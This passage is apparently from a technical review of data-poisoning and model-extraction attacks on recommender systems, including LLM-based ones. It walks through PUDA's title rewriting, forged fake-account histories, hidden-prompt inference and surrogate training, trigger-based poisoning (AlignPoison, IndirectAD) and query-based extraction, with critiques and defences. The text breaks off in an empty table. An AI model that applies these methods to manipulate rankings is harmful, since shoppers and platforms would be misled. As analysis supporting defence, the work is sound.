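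The tests used two Amazon product datasets and MicroLens, a short-video dataset. When forged histories made up 0.5 percent of the training data, the target item's HR@10 rose by the following amounts, in percentage points.

| Forged history | Industrial products | Office products | MicroLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, target | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random items, trigger, target | 19.9 | 15.0 | 11.3 |
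| AlignPoison | 36.7 | 21.5 | 23.2 |

Most of the effect on the two Amazon sets comes from placing the trigger directly before the target. At a budget of 1 percent on office products, random filler items did almost as well as AlignPoison's, at 33.5 points against 33.9. Choosing filler items only by popularity raised the target's HR@3 on office products by 4.8 points, compared with 10.0 points for random items.

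These figures count only histories that end in the trigger, so they are not comparable with DDSP's share of all users. The most popular trigger in the industrial data accounts for roughly 6 percent of training interactions. If the average gain of 36.7 points applied to it, the attack would change about 2 percent of all recommendation lists. A typical MicroLens trigger accounts for about 1 percent of interactions, so the attack would change about a quarter of a percent of lists. A seller might still value the attack because it reaches people who have just looked at a particular popular product.

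### Do forged interactions matter less when a model relies on content?

There is a good argument that fake accounts have less influence on a model that identifies items only by their content, because such a model has no separately learned vector for each item that the accounts could shift. Bao and colleagues infer that language models learn little about which items people choose together, which also supports this argument.

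The results without a trigger fit this argument. Zhang, Duan and colleagues tried four kinds of forged history without a trigger, including histories made with DDSP. Bandwagon histories gained up to 9.5 points in HR@10 on industrial products, but nothing else gained more than about 2. DDSP gained at most 2.1 points, whereas it had reached 3 to 6 percent of all users on recommenders that learn a vector for each item ID. The comparison is rough because the data and targets differ, and because Zhang, Duan and colleagues still measured success only on real histories that ended in a trigger, even when the forged histories had none.

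Content fixes the target's code, but the model still learns from interactions which codes tend to follow which. Forged histories that repeatedly pair a trigger item with the target can teach the model that link, even when the same number of scattered histories teaches it almost nothing. In one test, for a user who had just interacted with the digital caliper, a metal clamp was outside the top 50 before the attack and ranked first after it. Relying on content seems to protect a recommender much better against broad promotion than against promotion to the audience of one popular item. Zhang, Duan and colleagues did not run the same triggered attack on a recommender that uses item IDs, so it is unclear whether content reduces the effect of a trigger at all.

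## How does one attack use both, step by step?

PUDA, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, gives each target item a new title and creates fake accounts to interact with it. The attacker has already trained a surrogate model that imitates the victim, including a guess at the platform's hidden prompt. The rest of the attack has four steps.

1. The attacker collects items that customers or the recommender already favour.
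2. A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) rewrites the target's title in the style of those items, within limits on how much it may change.
3. A program builds a history for each fake account, one item at a time, with help from the surrogate.
4. The attacker retrains the surrogate on the public and forged interactions together. If the target gains exposure there, the attacker uses the same forged histories against the real system.

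### Choosing titles to imitate

The rewriting step needs examples to copy, which Zhao and colleagues call anchors. Some are popular items, which the attacker can find from figures the platform publishes. The others are items that the surrogate recommends often:

easy items = { i : F(i) ≥ γ }

F(i) is how often the surrogate recommends item i, and γ is a cut-off the attacker chooses. The attacker can count F(i) without querying the real system because the surrogate runs on their own computer. Zhao and colleagues found that some items with few interactions still appeared often in recommendations. These items are useful examples for the seller of an obscure product because something other than sales must explain their exposure, possibly their wording.

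The victim model in these experiments probably concentrated its recommendations on a few items more than the complete SPRec would. SPRec alternates between two training steps. In the first, the model learns to reproduce users' choices, and in the second, it learns to prefer those choices to its own earlier output, which discourages it from recommending the same few items to everyone. To save time, Zhao and colleagues used only the first step. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the second step lowered the top three items' share of recommendations on all four datasets, including a drop from 39 to 26 percent on Steam. Copying the items the model recommends most might therefore help an attacker less against the complete SPRec.

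PUDA also chooses its anchors less selectively than TextSimu, in which Wang, Gao and colleagues imitated only the popular items closest to the target. Zhao and colleagues describe no such matching for PUDA, so in a shop selling many kinds of beauty product, the anchors for an eyebrow pencil could include shampoo.

### Rewriting the title within limits

The language model first summarises the anchor titles' frequent keywords, typical structures (such as "The X of Y") and shared tone. It then writes new versions of the target's title. These must keep the product's core name, but may rearrange the rest to fit a common structure and describe the product's attributes more attractively.

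Two scores limit how far the new title, T′, may depart from the original, T. Semantic similarity compares their meanings:

semantic(T, T′) = e(T) · e(T′) / (‖e(T)‖ ‖e(T′)‖)

Here e converts a title into a vector, and ‖e(T)‖ is the vector's length. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the titles have little to do with each other. Lexical similarity compares the words themselves:

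lexical(T, T′) = number of words in both titles / number of different words in either title

A new title has to pass thresholds for both semantic and lexical similarity. For Amazon beauty products, Zhao and colleagues set these at 0.9 and 0.7, respectively. For books on Goodreads and games on Steam, they kept the semantic threshold at 0.9 but lowered the lexical threshold to 0.3 because the titles are shorter.

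The same edit lowers the lexical score much more for a short title than for a long one. Adding one word to a one-word game name lowers the score to 1/2, so a threshold of 0.7 would rule out any addition, while a threshold of 0.3 would allow two added words. At a threshold of 0.7, a seven-word title can gain three words (7/10) or have one word replaced (6/8, or 0.75), but not two (5/9, or 0.56).

The semantic threshold looks strict too. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested six methods of changing beauty product titles, GPT-3.5 rewrites and TextFooler's word swaps both had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the originals. Only adding words of praise to the end of the title averaged above 0.9. The two groups may have used different embedding models, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but many natural-sounding rewrites would probably fall short of 0.9.

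When a title fails either test, the language model tries again. After a maximum number of attempts, the attack uses the best title found, even if it has not passed. Zhao and colleagues do not define "best", give the maximum or report how often this happened. The thresholds therefore guide the rewriting but do not guarantee that the final title stays close to the original.

Neither score measures whether the new title would be recommended more often. TextSimu and TextFooler both use the recommender's responses to guide their edits. PUDA compares the new title only with the old one and relies on the anchors for its promotional effect. The attacker tests whether the attack works at the end, by retraining the surrogate. By then the data also includes the forged histories, so the test does not isolate the new title's effect.

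### The eyebrow pencil

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, PUDA rewrote the title of an unpopular beauty product from "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" to "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz".

The new title keeps five of the original title's seven words (Sorme, Eyebrow, Pencil, Soft and Gray) and adds "Waterproof", "Long-Wearing", "0.04" and "oz". The two titles have 11 different words between them, so their lexical similarity is 5/11, or about 0.45, well below the stated threshold of 0.7. Counting "Water Proof" and "Waterproof" as the same word raises it only to 6/9, or 0.67.

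This title may have got through because of the fallback, if the language model ran out of attempts and this version was the best available. Or the score may not have been calculated exactly. Under the published instructions, the language model evaluates the similarities itself, and it could easily get them wrong unless a separate program did the arithmetic.

The same table shows how four other attacks changed this title. Applying the lexical formula to the edited titles, ignoring punctuation, gives these scores.

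| Attack | Change to the title | Lexical similarity |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | "Sorme" becomes "color" | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| BertAttack | "Eyebrow" becomes "color" | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| DeepWordBug | "Eyebrow" becomes "Eyebrowh" | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| PuncAttack | "Eyebrow" becomes "Eyebrow??" | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| PUDA | Reordered, with details added | 5/11 = 0.45 |

The lexical test counts shared words, which is a poor way to judge whether a buyer would accept a title. All four titles would pass it, although one loses the brand, one loses the pencil's purpose, and two look mistyped. PUDA's title fails, but it is the only one a careful seller might have written. The semantic test might catch some of the bad titles.

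The added details also appear to be true. Walmart's listing for the *Sorme Cosmetics Defining Waterproof Eyebrow Pencil* gives the same size for the Soft Gray version and advertises it as waterproof and long-lasting. TextSimu's soap, by contrast, acquired a manufacturing process from a different product. But PUDA does not check facts. The original title does not mention a size, so "0.04 oz" must have come from elsewhere, perhaps another pencil's title or the language model's training data. The lexical score would have been the same if the model had written "0.08 oz".

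Zhao and colleagues print a promotion score (NDCG@10) beside each title, 0.0024 percent for the original and 0.0408 percent for PUDA's version. These scores match the averages for all five target beauty products, and the attack scores include the effect of fake accounts, so they do not show how much the new title helped this pencil.

### Building the fake histories

Zhao and colleagues argue that a better title is often not enough for a long-tail item because it has so few interactions. The attack therefore also uses fake accounts, each with a forged history as long as the average real one. Based on the dataset sizes, that is about nine items on Amazon beauty, 27 on Goodreads and six on Steam.

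The first item in each history is a popular one. To choose each later item, the program forms a pool of candidates:

C = R ∪ G ∪ P

R contains the surrogate's top suggestions for a user with the history so far, G contains the target items, and P contains the most popular tenth of the popular anchors. The symbol ∪ means the pool includes every item in any of the three sets. The program has to add the targets itself because the surrogate, like the system it imitates, would rarely suggest them. Items that are easy to recommend have no set of their own, but they will often be among the surrogate's suggestions.

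The program then tries adding each candidate c to the history h and scores the result:

score(c) = cos( e(h, c), ē )

Here e(h, c) is a vector for the text of the extended history, and ē is the average vector of real users' histories. The candidate with the highest score becomes the next item, and the process repeats until the history is long enough. The attack chooses items this way so that the fake accounts behave like ordinary customers.

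In the small shop with two hikers and two cooks, suppose that text about hiking has the vector (1, 0), text about cooking has (0, 1), and a history's vector is the sum of its items' vectors. The average real history then points in the direction (1, 1). Let the target's title be mostly about hiking, with the vector (0.8, 0.6), and let a fake account start with the tent. The candidates score as follows.

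| Candidate | Vector | Score as second item | Score as third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boots | (1, 0) | 0.707 | 0.949 |
| Wok | (0, 1) | 1.000 | 0.949 |
| Target | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.894 | 0.998 |

The program picks the wok second, because a tent and a wok together match the average exactly. It picks the target third. If the target's title were purely about hiking, like the boots, the program would still pick the wok second, and the target would only tie for third place.

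No real customer in this shop bought both a tent and a wok. A history can be close to the average of all customers without resembling any one of them. This weakens the argument that these histories look realistic, though the problem may be milder in real shops, where groups overlap more. Another weakness is that the program always takes the highest-scoring candidate, so two fake accounts that start with the same item would get identical histories unless the surrogate's suggestions vary from run to run.

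### Is the target always in the history?

The score favours closeness to average behaviour and gives the target no bonus, so the program may not choose the target even when it is in the pool. Under the published formulas, a fake account could finish its history without interacting with a target item, and would then do little or nothing to promote it. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the histories as ones that "explicitly encode strong preferences for the target item".

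Earlier attacks deliberately put the target item in the forged histories. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) alternates the target with other items, so the target fills about half the positions. It chooses items that are unlikely to appear with the target, so that the model learns that the target can follow any item. PUDA does nearly the opposite by preferring typical histories. AlignPoison, by Zhang, Duan and colleagues, puts the target at the end of every forged history.

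DDSP, an earlier attack with the same first author as PUDA, had the reverse problem because its surrogate favoured the target too strongly. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues added the diversity condition and removed items already in the history from the candidates. PUDA's surrogate does not have this bias while it generates histories, and the published rule does not exclude repeats. If one item's title kept the history closest to the average, the program could choose it several times in a row.

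At least some of the forged histories in the experiments probably included the targets, since exposure rose as Zhao and colleagues added more fake accounts. Their code may require this even though the paper doesn't mention it. Without that requirement, someone following the paper could build a much weaker attack, and it is hard to know how many of the forged histories had any effect.

The target's position in a fake account's history also matters. The recommender learns to recommend the target from examples in which the target is the correct next title. Zhao and colleagues set aside each user's last two interactions for validation and testing, but do not say whether they did the same for fake accounts. If they did, training would use only the first four items of a six-item history on Steam, and a target in fifth or sixth place would have no effect.

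### How the two parts could reinforce each other

Zhao and colleagues call the two parts complementary. When they tested titles altered by TextFooler and DeepWordBug, adding forged histories usually increased the items' exposure, and histories built by PUDA's method increased it most. They did not test why, so the explanations below are inferences from how the recommender works.

The most direct one concerns the distance by which the system ranks each item i, in the procedure that Bao and colleagues designed:

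D(i) = ‖e(i) − g‖

Here e(i) is the embedding of the item's title, and g is the embedding of the title that the language model generates. The attack can shorten the distance between them in two ways. Rewriting the target's title moves e(i). Training the model on forged histories that contain the target can move g towards the target, because the model learns to generate titles more like the target's.

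The model generates only one title, and items with similar embeddings fill the rest of the list. An item that resembles the titles the model generates most often could therefore appear on many lists without being generated itself. On the Steam data, three games made up 39 percent of recommendations. A target whose embedding was among the nine closest to each of those games would reach the top ten for roughly 39 percent of users, but the actual results were far lower.

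The semantic threshold limits how far an edit can move a title. If the title vectors all have length 1, a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 keeps the new title within √(2 − 2 × 0.9), or about 0.45, of the original. Two unrelated titles are about 1.41 apart, so an obscure game's unusual title cannot move close to a bestseller's without breaking the limit. The recommender uses its own embeddings, so the limit carries over only approximately, but the attacker still cannot close a large gap by editing the title alone. Forged histories can instead bring the model's output closer to the title.

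The title's wording could also make the forged histories more effective. A language model generates a title piece by piece, and the title's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. As an invented example, suppose a title has a rare brand name with a probability of 0.01 and three other words with a probability of 0.1 each, for a total of 0.00001. More familiar wording that raises the three words to 0.5 each would raise the total to 0.00125. If fake accounts then raise the brand's probability from 0.01 to 0.05, the total is multiplied by five with either wording, but it rises by 0.005 with the familiar wording and by only 0.00004 with the original. In real training, the probability of every part of the title would change at once. Gao and colleagues warn that titles made of common words can be recommended too often, which is consistent with this effect. Extra details such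 as "0.04 oz" could weaken the effect, because the model has to generate each additional word.

A rewritten title might even make the target more likely to appear in the fake accounts' histories. The program scores each history by its text, and a title that resembles those of popular products may bring that text closer to the average. This would happen only if the program built the histories with the new title. PUDA rewrites the title first, but Zhao and colleagues do not specify which title the program used.

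All of these effects depend on the language model learning from the forged histories, and the order of items may matter a great deal. In the AlignPoison tests by Zhang, Duan and colleagues, the model learned almost nothing from histories of random items followed by the target unless a chosen popular item came directly before the target. PUDA starts every history with a popular item and keeps other popular items in the pool, so the target will sometimes directly follow one, but its selection rule does not ensure this.

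## What can an attacker learn from a limited number of queries?

An attacker who cannot see inside a recommender can still submit a picture or a shopping history and see what it returns. The attacker can use these queries to test an attack on the real system and adjust it, or to train a surrogate model on the replies and design the attack there, as PUDA does. Direct testing measures the effect the attacker wants, but every trial takes place on the platform. With a surrogate, the attacker can run trials privately and without further queries, though they only help if the surrogate behaves like the real system.

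### Probing the real system

In *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, Cohen and colleagues probe a recommender that uses product photographs. The attacker wants to know how changing each pixel, p, would change the item's score, s. Such systems often extract the picture's features, f, with a publicly available network, so only the step from features to score is secret. The chain rule separates the two:

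∂s/∂p = ∂s/∂f · ∂f/∂p

The attacker can calculate the second factor without the platform. To estimate the first, the attacker uploads slightly altered versions of the picture and records the item's new score each time. Version k gives one equation,

(fₖ − f) · x = sₖ − s

in which x stands for the unknown ∂s/∂f. The network in the experiments produces 2,048 features, so an exact solution takes 2,048 uploads. With fewer uploads many solutions fit, and the attacker takes the smallest. This cheaper estimate also worked better. With all 2,048 uploads the attack failed, probably because the solution fitted the quirks of those particular pictures.

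Shops usually show a ranking rather than scores, so Cohen and colleagues replace the score with 1 − r/N, where r is the item's rank and N is the size of the catalogue. This approximation is crude, but the attack needs only the direction in which to move each pixel, and it worked about as well with rankings as with true scores.

After each estimate, the attacker changes every pixel by at most 1 on the scale of 0 to 255 and repeats the process, for up to 20 steps. With 32 trial pictures per step, one item needs 640 uploads. On Amazon clothing data, this put the item in the user's top 20 in 53 of 100 tests, and 240 uploads worked nearly as well. But in each test the attacker targeted a single user, whose purchase history they had to know and copy onto a fake account. When the attacker targeted all users and saw only the top 1 percent of each ranking, the item reached about 1.6 percent of them.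 That top 1 percent contains more than 4,500 products, far more than a shop would normally show.

Query counts can also greatly understate the work an attack requires. The title search by Zhang, Liu and colleagues needed about 230,000 recommendation lists per item, because each query involved checking the result for a large sample of users.

*PoisonRec* (Song et al., 2020) uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose what fake accounts do. The program injects fake behaviour into the recommender, observes the result and adjusts its strategy to earn a higher reward. Song and colleagues report good results against eight recommendation algorithms on four datasets. According to *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Chen, 2023), the reward is the number of times the system recommends the target item across all users. A seller might be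 able to roughly estimate this number from a listing's view count.

Time is the greater difficulty, because the attacker must wait for a full retraining cycle to get each reward. If a platform retrained once a day, 1,000 trials would take almost three years. The fake accounts from failed trials would also stay in the data unless the attacker or the platform removed them.

### Building a copy to practise on

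*Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) moves the trial and error to the attacker's own computer. The paper notes that retraining a live recommender takes hours to days, and that the attacker neither controls it nor knows when it happens. The attack, LOKI, simulates the live system by training several ordinary recommenders and combining their rankings by weighted voting. It then trains a reinforcement learning program on this simulator. Retraining the simulator after every trial would also be slow, so LOKI estimates how each forged history would shift the models' parameters and, through them, the target's score.

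LOKI needs almost no responses from the victim recommender, but only because it assumes the attacker can see every user's full history. With fake accounts equal to 3 percent of users, it raised the target items' display rate on one recommender to 5.5 percent, measured over just 20 users.

*Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) builds a surrogate without user histories, by crawling the lists of related items that sites such as Amazon and Airbnb show beside each product or listing. The surrogate gives each item a vector and moves it towards the vectors of the items on its list. The crawler made four requests a minute and was never blocked. The surrogate reproduced 74 percent of the top ten related items for products from across Amazon, 80 percent for Amazon books and 97 percent for Airbnb listings in Manhattan. The test items came from the crawled data, so these figures partly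 measure how well the surrogate reproduces lists it was trained on.

For ethical reasons, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested the attack itself only on recommenders they had trained. On Amazon music data, with fake accounts equal to 1 percent of users, the attack reached a hit ratio of 4.0 to 5.2 percent on three matrix factorization models. An attack using random filler items reached 0.9 percent, and the best attack with full knowledge of the algorithm and data reached 7.7 to 10.1 percent. Working from a copy was therefore about half as effective as having full knowledge.

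A sequential recommender accepts any history as input, so an attacker can also invent the histories. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) starts with a random item, asks the victim what comes next, adds one of the suggestions and repeats. The surrogate then learns to rank items as the victim did, by minimising

Σⱼ max(0, sⱼ₊₁ − sⱼ + m₁) + Σⱼ max(0, s′ⱼ − sⱼ + m₂)

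Here sⱼ is the surrogate's score for the item that the victim ranked in place j, and s′ⱼ is its score for a random item outside the list. The first sum penalises putting two items in the wrong order, and the second penalises giving too high a score to an item outside the list. The margins m₁ and m₂ set how large the gap between scores must be to avoid a penalty. If the victim ranked A just above B, and the surrogate gives A 2.0 and B 2.3 with a margin of 0.5, the penalty is 2.3 − 2.0 + 0.5 = 0.8.

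In *LLM4MEA*, Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025) changed how the attacker invents the histories. A language model simulates a shopper with steady tastes by choosing from the victim's suggestions, and the attacker adds some random histories to cover more of the catalogue. They measured agreement, the percentage of the victim's top ten that also appears in the surrogate's top ten. The table shows the results for three sequential recommenders on Amazon beauty products, with 5,000 invented histories.

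| Histories | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 62.6 | 64.1 | 70.1 |
| The 2021 method | 32.1 | 59.7 | 24.4 |
| LLM4MEA | 63.9 | 72.0 | 67.4 |

Random histories did surprisingly well here, though LLM4MEA had a clearer lead over them on video games from Steam. Random histories may also need far fewer queries, because an attacker can write one out and submit it once, whereas LLM4MEA needs the victim's suggestions at every step. LLM4MEA would need about 250,000 queries to build 5,000 histories of 50 items each, or 50,000 if the language model chose five items at a time. The language model cost only about 8 to 38 dollars.

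Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, try to get more out of each list. They assume that a shopper's attention falls steadily from the top of the list to the bottom. Place j gets the value αʲ⁻¹, and a second formula turns the values into shares that add up to 1:

share(j) = exp(αʲ⁻¹ / τ) / Σₖ exp(αᵏ⁻¹ / τ)

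The surrogate learns both to get the order right and to distribute its scores in these proportions. The next table shows the percentage agreement on the top ten, first for the better of two earlier methods and then for this one.

| Data | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 74.7 → 75.7 | 71.1 → 72.4 | 58.1 → 63.1 |
| Steam | 75.2 → 76.3 | 76.7 → 78.2 | 69.5 → 72.1 |
| Beauty | 38.1 → 46.8 | 42.4 → 43.3 | 34.5 → 36.2 |

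Most of the gains are between one and three points. The shares come from an assumption about shoppers, and the victim's reply still contains only a ranking. Zhang, Li and colleagues illustrate the assumption with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three items, but their actual settings (α = 0.97 and τ = 0.5) would give nearly equal shares of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31. For NARM on beauty products, random histories in the LLM4MEA tests reached 62.6 percent with the older formula. The choice of histories may therefore matter more than the formula, although the two sets of tests probably differed in other ways.

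### Explanations as extra information

An attacker learns more from each query if the platform explains its recommendations. A counterfactual explanation lists the smallest set of past purchases without which the system would not have recommended an item. Suppose a shop recommends a camping stove to someone who has bought a tent, boots, a wok and a knife. An attacker who sees only the recommendation might have to repeat the query without each item and then without each pair, up to ten queries, to discover that the tent and boots mattered, whereas an explanation would reveal this in one query.

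*The Dark Side of Explanations* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2023) uses such explanations in an attack called H-CARS. Its surrogate learns rules of the form "these purchases imply that item". Each explanation supplies a history for which the rule should hold and a slightly shorter one for which it should fail. On film data, the surrogate matched the victim better with explanations than without them, and the difference grew as the attacker saw more real interactions.

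It is less clear how much the explanations help the attack. When the attacker saw 30 percent of the data and had fake accounts equal to 5 percent of users, H-CARS put a target film in the top ten for 0.35 percent of users on one recommender, compared with 0.29 percent for the best rival attack. That dataset has 943 users, so the difference is about half a user. On the larger Yelp dataset, the figures were 0.16 and 0.12 percent, a difference of about 13 users. The rival attacks also received the explanations as training data, so these results do not show how much the explanations contributed.

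### How PUDA infers the prompt

In an LLM-based recommender, the instruction in the prompt is also hidden from the attacker. Zhao and colleagues use an evolutionary algorithm to search for a substitute.

1. GPT-4o reads some observed histories, each with the item that came next, and writes several instructions that could have produced those answers.
2. The surrogate uses each instruction to predict the next items, and the program scores the predictions.
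3. In a step called crossover, the language model combines the two best instructions into new ones. If one parent stresses the order of purchases and the other asks for a single title, a child might do both.
4. In a step called mutation, it rewrites some of the best instructions by changing words or structure.
5. The best instruction so far and all the new ones form the next generation. The search stops as soon as a generation brings no improvement.

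The score of an instruction P is

score(P) = average of hit( S(P, s), y )

over the observed histories s. S(P, s) is the surrogate's list of recommendations and y is the item the customer really chose next, so this is the hit ratio used as a measure of accuracy. (Zhao and colleagues allow other accuracy measures too.)

This formula does not include the victim. The search finds an instruction that helps the surrogate predict what customers do, which may not be the instruction the platform uses. That may not matter much to the attacker, who needs similar recommendations rather than the same wording. But the score does not measure whether the search recovers the hidden instruction, which is what Zhao and colleagues say it does.

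The search is also partly circular, because the surrogate that scores the instructions is itself trained with the winning instruction. Zhao and colleagues do not explain which version of the surrogate scores the instructions before there is a winner. If they had already trained it with an early guess, it would tend to give higher scores to instructions similar to that guess.

Some evidence suggests that the search helps. The surrogate matched the victim more closely with PUDA's instructions than with those from two other automatic methods, RLPrompt and APE, on all three datasets. The resulting attacks were also stronger. However, the comparison did not include a plain handwritten instruction, so it does not establish whether an attacker needs an elaborate search. With training on thousands of histories, the surrogate might learn the task under almost any sensible wording.

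### How PUDA trains the surrogate

In the next stage, the attacker makes small changes to each observed history, such as swapping two items, deleting one or keeping only part of the sequence. The attacker then submits each altered history to the victim once and adds the resulting recommendation to the training data, alongside the real histories. Because the altered histories are close to real ones, the recommendations show how the victim responds to realistic customer behaviour, which invented histories would not.

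The surrogate is a LLaMA language model with about 1 billion parameters, and the victim is a LLaMA model with about 3 billion. Training adjusts the surrogate's parameters to minimise the average of

−(1/|y|) Σₜ log S(yₜ | P\*, s, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where P\* is the winning instruction, y is the title of the next item and yₜ is its t-th piece. |y| is the number of pieces. The loss is small when the surrogate gives each piece of the right title a high probability, given the pieces before it. As written, the formula learns from one title per query, while the extraction methods above learn from a whole ranked list. PUDA may therefore be using only part of what each query returns.

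Zhao and colleagues gave the surrogate 20 percent of the real interactions in their main experiments, and also tested 10 and 30 percent. Agreement with the victim rose with each increase on all three datasets. It was much higher for the top 50 or 100 items than for the top five, and they concede that the highest positions remain hard to predict. Chance explains little of this difference, since two random lists of 100 items would overlap by only about 2.5 percent even in the smallest catalogue. An attacker can use such a surrogate to learn what sort of item the victim tends to recommend, but it is less reliable for predicting whether the target will reach the top ten.

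The agreement that Zhao and colleagues measured is probably close to the best case, because both models belong to the LLaMA family and went through the same kind of training for recommendation. A real attacker would not know which family the platform uses. Zhao, Jing and colleagues found that smaller sequential recommenders are easiest to copy when the surrogate has the same architecture as the victim. Edited titles and forged histories can also lose much of their effect on a different model. SharpAP is designed to reduce this loss for forged histories.

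### How many queries would PUDA need?

Zhao and colleagues describe the queries as limited but give no total. The dataset sizes allow a rough estimate. If 20 percent of the interactions means the histories of one user in five, and the attacker alters each history once, the attack needs about 8,000 queries on Amazon beauty products, 6,000 on Steam and 1,200 on Goodreads. Three alterations per history would triple these numbers.

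How hard it is to make 8,000 queries depends on what each query involves. In the experiments, the attacker passes a history directly to the model. An ordinary shop offers no such interface, so an account would have to build each history by clicking on or buying about nine products. Using a new account for each query would take about ten times as many accounts as the roughly 800 that PUDA uses for the attack itself. Reusing accounts would reduce the number needed, but earlier interactions might affect later results. A site that responds to clicks within a single visit would be much easier to probe than one that relies on purchases.

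The attacker also needs the real histories, but Zhang and Chen argue that most platforms keep them private. They add that even where a shop publishes a customer's review, the attacker cannot see what else that customer bought. Crawling reviews might still recover part of the history of people who review often, which is how researchers obtained the Amazon data. But a surrogate trained on these people's histories may imitate the recommender less well for everyone else.

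### Rate limits and shorter lists

A limit on requests would slow some of these attacks much more than others. At four requests a minute, the pace of the *Reverse Attack* crawler, 8,000 queries take about a day and a half, while 250,000 take six weeks. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues point out that an attacker can also spread requests over many machines. Limits on editing would hinder direct probing more than limits on requests would. If a shop let sellers change a picture once a day, the 240 uploads in the less demanding attack by Cohen and colleagues would take eight months. There is little evidence on how quickly a surrogate gets worse with fewer queries, because LLM4MEA uses a fixed 5,000 histories, and no query total is reported for PUDA or the attention-based method.

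The evidence for shorter lists is more direct. Zhao, Jing and colleagues varied the length from 10 to 200 items on beauty products, and the surrogate's recommendations matched the victim's more closely as the lists grew. They recommend short lists as a practical defence, since few people browse long ones. Short lists might weaken PUDA less than other attacks, because its training formula uses only one title per query. The results for direct probing are mixed. When Cohen and colleagues hid all but the top 1 percent of the ranking from their attacker, its success against VBPR fell from 53 to 23 percent on clothing but rose from 27 to 50 percent on electronics. They do not explain the rise.

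A platform can also make its answers less accurate. When Zhao, Jing and colleagues replaced a random tenth of each list, agreement between the NARM victim and its LLM4MEA copy fell from 64 to 45 percent. They call the effect on ordinary recommendations slight but give no measurement, and customers might well notice one irrelevant product in every ten. If the platform chose new random items for each request, an attacker could repeat a query and keep the items that recur, though this would take more queries.

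Zhang and Chen alter the lists more selectively. They doubt that a platform can identify an attacker's queries, because real shopping histories are so irregular that an odd one does not stand out. Their defence, GRO, trains the recommender alongside a student model that learns to copy it. The recommender learns to produce lists that are useful to customers but mislead the student. Zhang and Chen report that this made extracted copies much worse while preserving the recommender's usefulness. The student learns from ranked lists, using the same kind of formula as the 2021 extraction method. PUDA's surrogate learns from the text of titles instead, so the defence might not work as well against it.

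## How many fake accounts does it take?

Studies usually limit the number of fake accounts to a percentage of the number of real users. The limit is 2 percent in PUDA and 1 percent in SharpAP, which helps forged histories work on unfamiliar recommenders. The table converts these percentages into numbers of accounts and shows how many forged interactions they would produce, assuming each fake account is as active as an average user.

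| Attack | Data | Real users | Fake accounts | Forged interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUDA | Amazon beauty | 40,226 | 805 | 7,100 |
| PUDA | Steam | 29,876 | 598 | 3,600 |
| PUDA | Goodreads | 6,031 | 121 | 3,200 |
| SharpAP | Amazon books | 52,643 | 526 | 30,000 |
| SharpAP | Gowalla | 13,149 | 131 | 4,300 |
| SharpAP | MovieLens | 6,014 | 60 | 2,300 |

On a platform with 100 million users, 2 percent would be two million accounts. If each made nine purchases, as in the beauty data, the attacker would have to forge about 18 million purchases.

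An attacker might not need that many. In the small shop with hikers and cooks, the target's score depended on the ratio of fake accounts to real hikers, and the number of cooks made no difference. A seller who wants to reach only the 100,000 hikers on a huge platform might therefore need 2,000 fake accounts, or 2 percent of the number of hikers. This is only a rough guide, because a real recommender fits all its users together.

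### Larger budgets and busier accounts

Zhao and colleagues varied PUDA's budget of fake accounts from 0.5 to 2 percent, or from about 200 to 805 accounts on the beauty data. On all three datasets, the target items appeared in more top 50 lists with each increase. But 805 accounts and the new titles together put a target in the top ten for only about a dozen more users.

Xie and colleagues tested fake-account budgets of up to 9 percent against LightGCN, a recommender that learns from a graph of users and items. Larger budgets helped the attack more on MovieLens, which has 3,232 films, than on Gowalla, which has 14,007 places. The researchers attribute this to catalogue size. Large shops have far bigger catalogues than either, so a given percentage of fake accounts might achieve less there.

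The attack's strength also depends on how many items each fake account interacts with. As that number rose from half the average for real users to four times the average (19 to 152 films on MovieLens), the attack grew stronger and then weaker, probably because the extra items added noise. For example, a fake account posing as a hiker no longer looks much like one if it also buys woks and knives. Adding interactions to each account can therefore only partly make up for having too few accounts.

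### Promoting an easier item first

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed the attack in *IndirectAD* to work with fake accounts equal to 0.05 percent of users. They say earlier attacks needed more than 1 percent to have a noticeable effect, although Fang and colleagues had reported large relative gains at 0.5 percent.

IndirectAD promotes a second item, called the trigger, along with the target. Suppose a seller wants readers of crime novels to see a book about beekeeping. Few of them would be interested, so the seller picks a crime novel that is already close to being recommended to them and needs only a little promotion. The fake accounts buy both books. The recommender learns that the two go together, and the beekeeping book gains some of the novel's new exposure. AlignPoison also uses a trigger, but to reach people who have just interacted with it, whereas IndirectAD uses it to reach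 a wider group.

The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on part of the platform's data.
2. For each possible trigger, the attacker makes one round of changes to promote it and measures how far the attack's loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger.
3. Each fake account gets some random items plus the trigger and the target.
4. The attacker adjusts the accounts' items over 50 rounds, retraining the surrogate along the way.

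The fourth step minimises

α · L(target) + (1 − α) · L(trigger)

where each L is small when the surrogate ranks that item highly for the intended audience. Mao and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives the two items equal weight. Other values made little difference.

The surrogate was WRMF, as in the main SharpAP tests. The victims were WRMF and two neural networks, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. All three learn only from interactions. The table shows the percentage of the intended audience with the target in their top 20, before and after the attack.

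| Data | Fake accounts | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
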